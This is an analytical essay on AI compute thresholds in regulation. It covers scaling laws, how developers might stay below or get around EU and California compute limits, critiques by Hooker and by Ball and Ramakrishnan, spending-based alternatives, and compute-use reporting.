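The examples so far are old, and their models are small by today's standards. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for its newer models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's latent abilities, and later stages as ways of drawing them out. The figures are the pretrained models' losses on held-out data from OpenAI's own code.

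GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. OpenAI saw new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. It had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the important results began when it moved to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity. He expects more to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

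These losses can't be compared with the values of about 2 in the scaling-law papers, because code is more predictable than ordinary text and OpenAI uses a different tokenizer. It is also unclear how large the improvement is, because OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its own code, the equivalent of E. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.3, or about half if it is 0.6.

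The series fits the pattern that Du and colleagues found in much smaller models, where abilities appear once the loss falls low enough. It is weaker evidence than theirs because many other things also changed between models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that loss and mathematical ability improved together, but asks how much of that relationship is causal and how much reflects everything improving over time. He also notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning adds a great deal of capability without lowering the loss. The loss measurements are also in doubt, because the held-out dataset is small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have shifted the numbers.

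Loss figures from different companies are comparable if they are measured with the same test data and tokenizer. Microsoft made such a comparison with OpenAI's permission and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That puts the two models at a similar level of pretraining, but it doesn't show how much compute either company used.

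### The same-method condition

The scaling law compares models built by the same method, meaning the same architecture, training algorithm and kind of data, all equally well tuned. Within one method, less compute gives a higher loss. When the methods differ, the model trained with less compute can have a higher or lower loss, and the 2022 paper contains the most famous example.

DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Following their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. A few other details differed, such as the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), but the main change was the balance between size and data.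 The re-fitted formula implies that a well-balanced model would have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

Better data can have a similar effect. Du and colleagues mention LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model that beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, thanks to more training tokens and better filtering. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, because higher-quality data may bring it out with less compute. A more recent case is GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest pretraining effort up to early 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

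Under the re-fitted exponents, a method that lowers the reducible loss by a third makes up for a tenfold cut in compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so it takes a lot of extra compute to improve a model through compute alone. For the same reason, a modest gain from better methods can replace a lot of compute.

OpenAI's series doesn't meet the same-method condition, because the company changed its architectures, data and training methods as well as its compute between GPT-3.5 and its latest models. It attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, without saying how much each contributed. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The series therefore supports the link from loss to capability, but it can't show that the lower losses required more compute. The evidence for that still comes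 from the controlled experiments, which are strong but mostly concern models far smaller than those the laws cover.

Some methods for improving models work only in large ones, so better methods don't always make compute less important. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to reason step by step before answering gave no advantage until training compute reached about 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning on written instructions hurt models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less and helped those trained with 10^23, although another team soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. In other cases, researchers suspected the method when the model only needed more compute. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and OpenAI suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later managed the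 task with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

The same-method condition also restricts a single developer less than it restricts the industry over several years. A developer starting a training run has one best method available and can use it at 10^25 FLOP or at 10^26. The smaller run will have the higher loss, and may lack abilities that no one could have identified in advance. Two or three years later, the developer's method will have changed, and the scaling law for the old method doesn't show whether 10^25 FLOP is still too little.

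## Why a frontier developer cannot easily stay below a threshold

A developer can calculate a training run's compute before starting it, so it can plan a run that ends just below a threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that this is a poor way to escape regulation because it produces a weaker model.

### The circumvention argument

The first four steps of the argument come from Heim and Koessler. The last two steps add the commercial reasoning that makes it a prediction about what companies will do.

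1. When a developer plans a training run, it has one best combination of architecture and training algorithm available.
2. With that combination, less training compute produces a less capable model.
3. Legislators set compute thresholds to reach the most capable models, because those could do the most harm.
4. A developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold therefore also cuts the capability that the rule is aimed at.
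5. A frontier developer earns its money by having models at least as good as its rivals'.
6. It will therefore train the larger model and accept the legal duties.

A threshold based on test scores would be easier to get around than one based on compute. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might be able to change a model's score on a specific benchmark without making the model much less capable. Developers have no similar way to reduce training compute if they keep the same training method.

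Step 4 compares the smaller model with the larger one that the same developer could have built at the same time. The smaller model is weaker, but it may still be dangerous. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations in 2026 could be far more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2023, when the American threshold first appeared. Heim and Koessler reply that this is ordinary progress. That is a fair description of the developer's motives, but a regulator worried about what models can do has the same problem whatever the motive. Heim and Koessler's remedy is to update the threshold.

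### Why leaders spend their savings on stronger models

When methods improve, a developer can build the same model with less compute or a better model with the same compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why the companies with the most compute can stay ahead even as training a given model takes less compute.

They start from the falling price of a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Such savings have two effects:

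- The **access effect**: more developers can afford to train a model with a given level of performance.
- The **performance effect**: every developer can get better performance for the money it already spends.

Suppose three developers can use up to 3 × 10^26, 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^24 operations to train a model, and a model with some new ability initially takes 3 × 10^26. At first, only the largest developer can build one. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds every year, the middle developer can build one after about 2.1 years and the smallest after about 4.2. But by the time the middle developer can do so, the largest can use the same 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that would have taken 3 × 10^27 with the old methods, so it is as far ahead as before.

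Pilz and colleagues combine cheaper hardware and better algorithms in one measure, performance per dollar, but only better algorithms help a company stay below a threshold, because they reduce the number of operations needed to train a model. Cheaper chips let companies buy more operations, so more companies exceed the threshold.

The model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from new methods, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. In reality, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. They may also discover methods that they keep to themselves. Private methods are a further advantage for the leaders, as Pilz and colleagues point out, but they also weaken the circumvention argument. A company whose methods are 3.3 times as efficient as its rivals' could use 9 × 10^25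 operations to match models they trained with 3 × 10^26. If it aimed only to match its rivals, it could be at the frontier and still below the American threshold.

Whether a company would be content with staying below a threshold depends on the market. Some abilities appear after only a small increase in compute, and the first company to have one may enjoy a temporary monopoly. In algorithmic trading or litigation, where one side gains by beating the other, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot. Other tasks have a performance ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a developer that specialized in this would gain almost nothing from more compute, and smaller competitors could catch up. Frontier developers sell general-purpose models for work as varied as programming and scientific research, so they are unlikely to reach a ceiling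 on every task at once.

### The price of stopping at 9 × 10^25

Suppose a developer has the chips, data and money for a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, but stops at 9 × 10^25 to stay below the American threshold. This cuts its compute by a factor of 3.33. With the two scaling exponents from the 2022 fit and its correction, 0.154 and 0.178, the reducible loss is higher by:

3.33^0.154 ≈ 1.20, or 20%

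3.33^0.178 ≈ 1.24, or 24%

Under the re-fitted formula, the optimal model for the larger budget has about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion training tokens. For the smaller budget, it has about 850 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. The smaller model's total loss is only about 0.7% higher, and nobody can tell beforehand which abilities, if any, it would lack as a result.

It is easier to see what the developer gives up by converting the cut into time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the developer has to wait until better methods make up for the missing factor of 3.33:

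3^t = 3.33, so t ≈ 1.1 years

About 13 months later, the developer could build the model it gave up and still stay below the threshold. That is a long time in this industry. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research and development to leading a quarter of it within six months.

The delay also grows if rivals keep increasing their compute. At the average growth rate since 2010, about fourfold a year, a rival that used 3 × 10^26 operations this year would use 1.2 × 10^27 next year. A developer still at 9 × 10^25 would then have about one-thirteenth of the rival's compute, a reducible loss 49% to 59% higher, and a delay of about 2.4 years. However, growth has not always been that steady. If rivals stay at 3 × 10^26, the delay remains 13 months.

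The smaller run saves money, but not much by these companies' standards. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, assuming a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. At that price the developer saves about $150 million, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

A developer that stays below the threshold avoids legal duties, but in California these are mainly paperwork, and a large developer probably already has staff who do similar work for the European Union. Giving up a year of progress to avoid them would be a bad decision. Staying below could make more sense if crossing the threshold exposed a company to the shutdown power that Governor Newsom has proposed, or if the company had found that the extra pretraining added little that its customers wanted.

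### What counts toward the total

A developer that stays below a threshold loses this much capability only if it actually uses less compute. If a law counted only some of the compute, the developer could shift work to the uncounted part and might lose very little.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining because scaling laws describe pretraining compute, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it, and regulators could hardly require a new measurement after every fine-tuning run. Under such a rule, the developer in the example could stop pretraining at 9 × 10^25 operations and use the other 2.1 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can match the gain from a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their advice was practical for the models of 2024, but it is in tension with their claim that thresholds are hard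 to circumvent.

European and Californian lawmakers chose to count more compute. The European AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It also treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, even after release, so the provider can't restart the count by renaming a new version.

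The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts compute from the original run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. The act also covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, so the developer has to comply before the run gets that far.

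The table shows how the two sets of rules treat some simple ways of keeping the official total down.

| What a developer might do | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain below the threshold and go past it in post-training | Both stages count | Both stages count |
| Train several models and merge their parameters | The compute for all of them counts | No specific rule |
| Have a model write private training data | The writing counts, including any text the developer discards | No specific rule |
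| Train on the outputs of a stronger model | Producing the outputs counts, but training the stronger model does not | No specific rule |
| Use less precise arithmetic | Every operation counts equally | Integer and floating-point operations both count |

The 9 × 10^25 operations in the example have to cover post-training as well as pretraining. If post-training uses a fifth as much compute as pretraining, the developer must stop pretraining at 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

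The largest gap in the European count concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A 900-billion-parameter "teacher" trained with 10^26 operations would use about 1.8 × 10^24 to generate a trillion tokens. Training a 50-billion-parameter "student" on those tokens and 14 trillion others would take another 4.5 × 10^24. The student's official total would be 6.3 × 10^24, below the European threshold, even though part of the student's ability may come from the teacher's training run, which was 16 times as large.

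A teacher released in Europe would come under the act itself. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they go on the market, so a teacher kept in-house might not be covered. California's law depends less on release. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer must regularly send California summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use.

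Developers might also divide the work between companies. Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, since most fine-tuning uses far less compute. The original provider can't use the rule to hand off its own work, because the guidelines count anything another company does on its behalf as part of the original model. California defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a company that adds a modest amount of training to another's frontier model doesn't appear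 to become one.

Europe's act also classifies a model as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", however little compute went into it. The Commission can designate such models on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. So the law could still apply to a developer that matched the frontier with 9 × 10^24 operations. The Commission would have to notice the model first, though, because at present only compute triggers the duty to notify.

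The California Legislature gave the state no comparable power. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, but it left that problem to later legislation.

More detailed counting rules would close some of the gaps, but probably not for long. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers a reason to design systems that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting". They expect new training methods to appear in less than a year, which is faster than most legislatures can revise a law.

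### Concealing a run

A company could also cross the threshold without reporting it. Hidden or dispersed training is possible in principle, and regulators would find it harder to detect than an ordinary run in one large data center. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (Transformer, 2024) dismisses this worry, arguing that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when they would have a good chance of eventually getting caught.

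In Europe, a company that did so would risk restricted access to the market and a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission has had the power to impose these penalties and to evaluate models since 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. CNN Chile put Anthropic's revenue for January to September 2026 at $33.2 billion, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. Losing access to the European market could cost more. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act delayed some duties for high-risk systems but did not suspend those for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

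California's penalties are much smaller. They apply only to large frontier developers, only the state's attorney general can sue for them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is less than 2% of what Heim and Koessler estimated a training run of 10^26 operations would cost, so the fine alone would hardly deter anyone. A company would have more to fear from its customers and investors if they learned of the violation.

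The chance of getting caught is harder to judge. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Erben and colleagues suggest several checks that would help a small team:

- compare a developer's estimate from its hardware with one from the size of its model and dataset
- ask cloud companies for records of large computing jobs
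- keep a register of large computing clusters and their owners
- investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute

Comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new legal powers or international agreements, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies. Comparing reported compute with model performance cannot distinguish a company that hides most of its compute from one with unusually good methods, because both would report little compute and release a strong model. Regulators can therefore use this check only to decide which companies to investigate.

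Employees may be a better source. Many people work on a frontier model, and any of them might know roughly how much compute it took. California's act forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against employees who report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, but only if those employees are responsible for addressing critical safety risks. If they sue and win, a court can award them their legal costs. An engineer who runs the training cluster might not be covered, despite knowing much more about the compute.

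Together, these factors make concealment a bad risk for a large company with thousands of employees, outside investors and customers in Europe. The case is weaker for a developer with little European business to lose. It also doesn't apply to a company that openly trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, because that company isn't lying about its compute.

### The conditions the argument needs

The circumvention argument holds only if the law counts all the compute that makes a model more capable. European and Californian law can both leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, and neither counts the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. If a developer can get the same improvement from uncounted compute, it can stay below a threshold without making the sacrifice calculated above.

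Staying below a threshold is also hard only for a developer competing at the frontier. A company that sells a cheap model for routine work may have no use for 10^26 operations, so the threshold doesn't constrain it. Legislators generally want this result, and California's findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A leading company that competes on price, speed or better post-training is a harder case, because it might choose a smaller pretraining run for business reasons and fall below the threshold without trying to.

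Finally, the threshold must be lower than the amount of compute that frontier capability requires. Otherwise a developer can build one of the best models in the world without crossing it, and it hardly helps a regulator that the developer could have built an even better one with more compute. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given level of capability, so a fixed threshold meets this condition only as long as leading developers don't shrink their training runs in response. It looks doubtful that the American threshold meets the condition, since Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 operations.

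## The case that training compute is a poor guide

Critics object to compute thresholds for different reasons. Some think regulators can learn too little from training compute about what a model can do, and even less about how dangerous it is. Others accept that compute matters but think regulators should look at the whole company rather than a single training run.

The best-known version of the first complaint is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). It concludes that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker then headed the research lab at Cohere, which sells language models. Cohere also published a shorter version for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

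### Small models that beat large ones

Much of Hooker's evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on a standard set of tests. In about two years, the average score of the best models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. Meanwhile, more and more large models scored below the best small one. Hooker reports that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and that Cohere's own Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

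These comparisons measure models by parameter count, whereas the scaling laws are based on the number of training operations. The newer small models were trained on far more text than the older large ones, so they took more compute than their size suggests. The table estimates training compute for three of the models as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
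|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |

Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took only about 5 times as much compute. BLOOM is also 22 times the size of Llama 3 8B but took about half as much compute. An 8-billion-parameter model like Aya would match BLOOM's compute after training on about 8 trillion tokens, which was not unusual in 2024, so the comparison with BLOOM provides little evidence about compute.

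The comparison with Falcon is better evidence for Hooker's argument. Falcon was trained on about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the compute-optimal ratio, while Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900. The re-fitted scaling law predicts that Llama 3 8B's reducible loss would be about 80% higher than Falcon's. If Llama 3 8B still did better on the tests, the reason must be something the scaling law leaves out.

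Hooker lists several things besides training compute that affect what a model can do. Removing duplicates and low-quality documents from the training data lets a developer get the same result with less text and therefore less compute. Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences makes a model much more useful while adding little compute, as does giving it a search tool or letting it read longer documents. A new architecture can completely change the relation between compute and capability. Deep neural networks took over image recognition in 2012, and any earlier forecast of what a given amount of compute could achieve would have been useless soon afterwards.

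Hooker expects another such change because today's networks learn inefficiently. They pick up common patterns early in training but need much more size and compute to learn rare ones. This may also support the case for using training compute as a guide, because instructions for making a pathogen are presumably rare in training text and so could be among the things that mainly large models learn.

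### How rough a filter can be

Heim and Koessler want to use training compute only as a first filter. For that purpose, it is enough that among models from the same period, those with far more training compute are usually more capable. This is reasonable to expect because developers at any one time know many of the same methods. Caputo (2025) writes that governments can see which companies are gathering the resources for a large run, roughly predict what it will produce, and concentrate on those companies. But Caputo also warns that rules based on pretraining lose their justification if pretraining stops being the main source of progress.

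Hooker's pairs barely weaken this modest claim. Llama 3 8B came out seven months after Falcon and almost two years after BLOOM. Training each of the three took fewer than 4 × 10^24 operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was stronger than any of them, and outsiders estimate that its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A regulator using the European threshold would have examined GPT-4 and not the other three, which seems about right.

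How well a compute threshold filters models depends on how much the efficiency of training methods varies at a given time. Suppose the most efficient serious developer needs a third as much compute as the least efficient one for the same capability. Ranking models by compute can then put two models in the wrong order if their compute differs by less than a factor of 3, but not if it differs by a factor of 100. Nearly all the mistakes will therefore involve models close to the threshold. This is tolerable if few important models are close to it, but a serious problem if the leading models are.

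*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Ball and Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives an example that is harder for defenders of training compute to answer. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. At mathematics and programming, skills that matter for cyberattacks, o1-mini beat many frontier models of the day, including larger ones. A few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both. OpenAI didn't publish the models' sizes, but a Microsoft paper, perhaps by accident, gave figures of roughly 300 billion parameters for an early version of o1 and 100 billion for o1-mini. Reinforcement learning and longer computation at the time of use made the difference, though how far these can replace pretraining is a separate question.

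The defenders' reply that a filter needs only a rough correlation with risk justifies false alarms much better than misses. A developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold has to run some evaluations and file some documents, but a dangerous model below the threshold triggers no evaluation, so the mistake may go unnoticed. To catch such models, a regulator needs a second way to bring them under the rules, such as the European Commission's power to designate models, which California lacks.

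Hooker also objects that nobody has justified the particular thresholds. To choose 10^25 or 10^26 on scientific grounds, legislators would have to know at what scale dangerous abilities appear, but scaling laws predict loss much better than abilities. Many of these laws were fitted to fewer than 100 models. Coding ability has improved fairly regularly over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic. Legislators also have to look several years ahead, where forecasts are worst, while a developer planning its next training run extrapolates only a short distance.

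The European Commission's answer, which Cohere quotes, is that the abilities of models above its threshold "are not yet well enough understood". On this view, the threshold marks the limit of people's experience with models, so regulators can set it without knowing what larger models can do. That is a reasonable way to choose a threshold, but the threshold goes out of date as soon as people have some experience with larger models.

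Finally, capability and risk are different. Hooker imagines two models with the same training compute, one with safety training and one without. A compute threshold does not distinguish between them. Training compute also does not reflect who can use a model, or what tools or other models it works with. Defenders of thresholds can accept all of this, because they would leave such judgments to the evaluations that follow the initial filter. The objection is stronger against a law in which crossing the threshold determines which precautions a company must take.

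### Specialized models in biology

Models trained on proteins or DNA typically need far less compute than language models. Executive Order 14110 therefore had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Hooker notes that by mid-2024 a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded the biological threshold sixfold, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. xTrimoPGLM used about 6 × 10^23 operations, which was still less than 1/150 of the general threshold.

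Hooker concludes that the threshold of 10^23 may have been too low, because these models did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. Hooker also concludes that the order was easy to avoid, because a developer who kept biological sequences to less than half of the training data faced only the general threshold of 10^26. Galactica-120B and a small protein model based on Llama both had some ability with biological sequences, but neither counted as a "biological" model by this definition. A user can also supply the specialist data after training, since some models could already read two million tokens at once in 2024.

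Ball and Ramakrishnan add a case in which a company has two models, neither very dangerous alone. One is a powerful agent that has no secret information about pathogens, and the other is a much weaker model that does. Together they could pose a serious risk, and a rule that assesses each model separately would miss it.

Heim and Koessler's argument is about general-purpose models, so a defender can fairly say that biological models need a rule of their own, but the main compute laws don't currently supply one. The executive order is no longer in force, and under California's definition, a model trained only on proteins would probably not count as a foundation model, however much compute it took. Hooker doubts that a separate threshold for each field would work well, because governments would have to set and update all of them and developers would have an incentive to pick the most convenient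 category.

### Why a fixed number goes stale

Dean Ball had been arguing against thresholds in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, before the Carnegie paper. His article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* appeared after Governor Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It argues that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more companies, including startups. Legislators could raise the threshold to spare them, but it would then miss small models that better methods have made capable. Eighteen months after GPT-4 came out, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on some important benchmarks.

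The dilemma arises because a threshold can serve two purposes. If legislators want to watch the companies at the frontier, the threshold should rise as those companies use more compute. If they want to catch every model that could, say, help design a weapon, it should fall as developers learn to build such a model with less compute. A fixed threshold won't serve either purpose for long. Heim and Koessler's advice to update the threshold is sound, but a legislature has to choose a purpose before it can know whether to raise or lower it. Ball concedes that thresholds are "a perfectly reasonable approximation" for what the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years.

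Later versions of SB 1047 partly remedied this by covering a model only if its compute also cost at least $100 million. The effective threshold would have risen automatically as compute got cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26, and if prices halve, it buys 2.9 × 10^26. A rising threshold protects startups but makes the other half of Ball's dilemma worse.

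Hooker proposes giving up fixed thresholds. Each year, regulators would rank models and examine the top 5% to 10%, much as the European Union defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. They would rank models using an index of several measures, at most one of which would be compute, and tests for the dangers that most worry the government. They would rank biological models separately from chatbots. Hooker also wants standard rules for counting operations.

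An index of this kind would probably identify dangerous models more accurately than compute does. But it would lose compute's main advantage, because a developer could not know before training whether its model would rank in the top tenth. A fixed share also doesn't adjust to the number of dangerous models. If a third of one year's models could help with a cyberattack, regulators would still examine only a tenth. The result also depends heavily on which models regulators rank. Hobbyists publish thousands of small variants, and including them would push almost every commercial model into the top 5%.

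Ball also worries about enforcement. A developer might spread one training run over several data centers so that no single site performs enough operations to attract attention. The legal total would stay the same, because the laws count operations wherever they take place. But splitting the run would defeat rules that require data centers to check the identity of very large customers, if those rules apply to each site separately. Ball did not expect the leading American companies to hide a run this way and was more concerned about other developers.

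### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that frontier AI takes enormous resources, but they would base regulation on a company's spending rather than a model's training compute. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks counts, so a company that makes only image classifiers would not be covered. A legislature could choose another sum, or count only spending on compute.

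Part of the case is that training compute is getting harder to define. It's unclear whether to count a run that crashed and had to restart, or the compute a model uses to keep learning while customers use it. A developer could also use a model above the threshold to invent a better architecture, then use that architecture to train a new model that stays below the threshold. The new model's strength comes partly from the old model's compute, but it's hard to say how much, especially if people helped invent the architecture.

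They also point out that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together as a team. Drug regulators approve one product at a time because a drug stays the same once it is on the market, but banks and insurers, whose products change quickly, already face rules that depend on the size of the firm. AI models also change quickly. Under a company-level law, nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using.

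A $1 billion spending test would clearly separate today's companies. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for research and other internal use in the first half of 2026, while MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year. A company also couldn't escape such a test by training a smaller model, because shrinking the final run would barely change its total compute. If the final run takes a tenth of development compute, roughly its share of OpenAI's spending in 2024, a company whose final run uses 9 × 10^25 operations would use about 9 × 10^26 in total.

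A spending threshold might go out of date as quickly as a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect to update it much less often, because companies change more slowly than models, but Anthropic's figures make this doubtful. Its entire compute bill for 2023 was $433 million, so a $1 billion threshold might have missed it that year, when it was already one of the leading developers. Its compute spending has since grown about fourfold a year, which is also the long-run growth rate of training compute. A spending threshold that fell behind this growth would at least err by covering too many companies instead of missing the leaders.

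Legislators can combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that covers all of a company's risky activities once it has trained a single model above 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53, passed two months later, partly works this way. But SB 53's revenue test only narrows the law. A company with $50 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 would not count as a frontier developer.

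A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would treat compute as one sign among several. A company is large enough to be covered if it meets any two of six tests:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research and development
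- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training with more than 10^26 operations
- more than 500 employees

A rich company could not avoid this by keeping its models small. But a lean startup that trained a very large model might avoid it by meeting only the compute test, though SB 53 would cover that startup.

Measures based on company size or spending all cover some harmless work. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that ordinary measures of company size would cover huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition avoids the worst of this by counting only spending on general-purpose models, but someone must then decide which engineers and chips at a company like Amazon or Meta were working on those models. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries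 to escape the definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with that, since banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one, and with so few firms at the frontier an attempt would be obvious.

The more serious problem is that a company-level test can miss a small company with a strong model. Bommasani and colleagues give DeepSeek as an example and advise against general developer-level thresholds for that reason. But a compute threshold can miss DeepSeek too. The base model for DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Even with another fifth added for post-training, the total is less than half the European threshold. Tests of the finished model would have identified it. Bommasani and colleagues consider such tests promising but say that nobody has settled which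 ones to trust. They conclude, much as Heim and Koessler do, that if legislators use training compute at all, it should be an easily applied first filter and never the only measure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They would put money into making critical infrastructure harder to attack if many companies could build such a model. They maintain that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

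### Reporting how compute is divided

A company's total compute shows how much it can do but not how it uses that compute, which outsiders know little about. Frontier developers do not systematically report how much compute they give to experiments directed by AI, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the research organization RAND. Anthropic's figures for one week in July are a rare exception.

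Dean and Larsen describe how regular reporting might work. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, who started the job and which code, data or model it used. It would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sort the jobs using both AI and human judgment. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capability work, even if it also improves safety. The company would then publish the share of compute used for each category, for instance every two weeks, along with an estimate of its error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capability work. An outside auditor would check the result.

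The goal is to verify that companies are slowing down, and a compute threshold can't do that. In one hypothetical example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts capability research from 66% to 20% of its compute and uses 51% to serve customers. It still uses all its chips and earns money.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand a company determined to cheat. The company might rent chips that never appear in the log, or describe capability research as something else. They believe stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all chips, it would be about 100,000 H100s in a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025. Running at 30% of their top speed, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over five weeks. Reports of this kind can therefore show the general direction of a company's work, but they can't replace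 information about individual runs.

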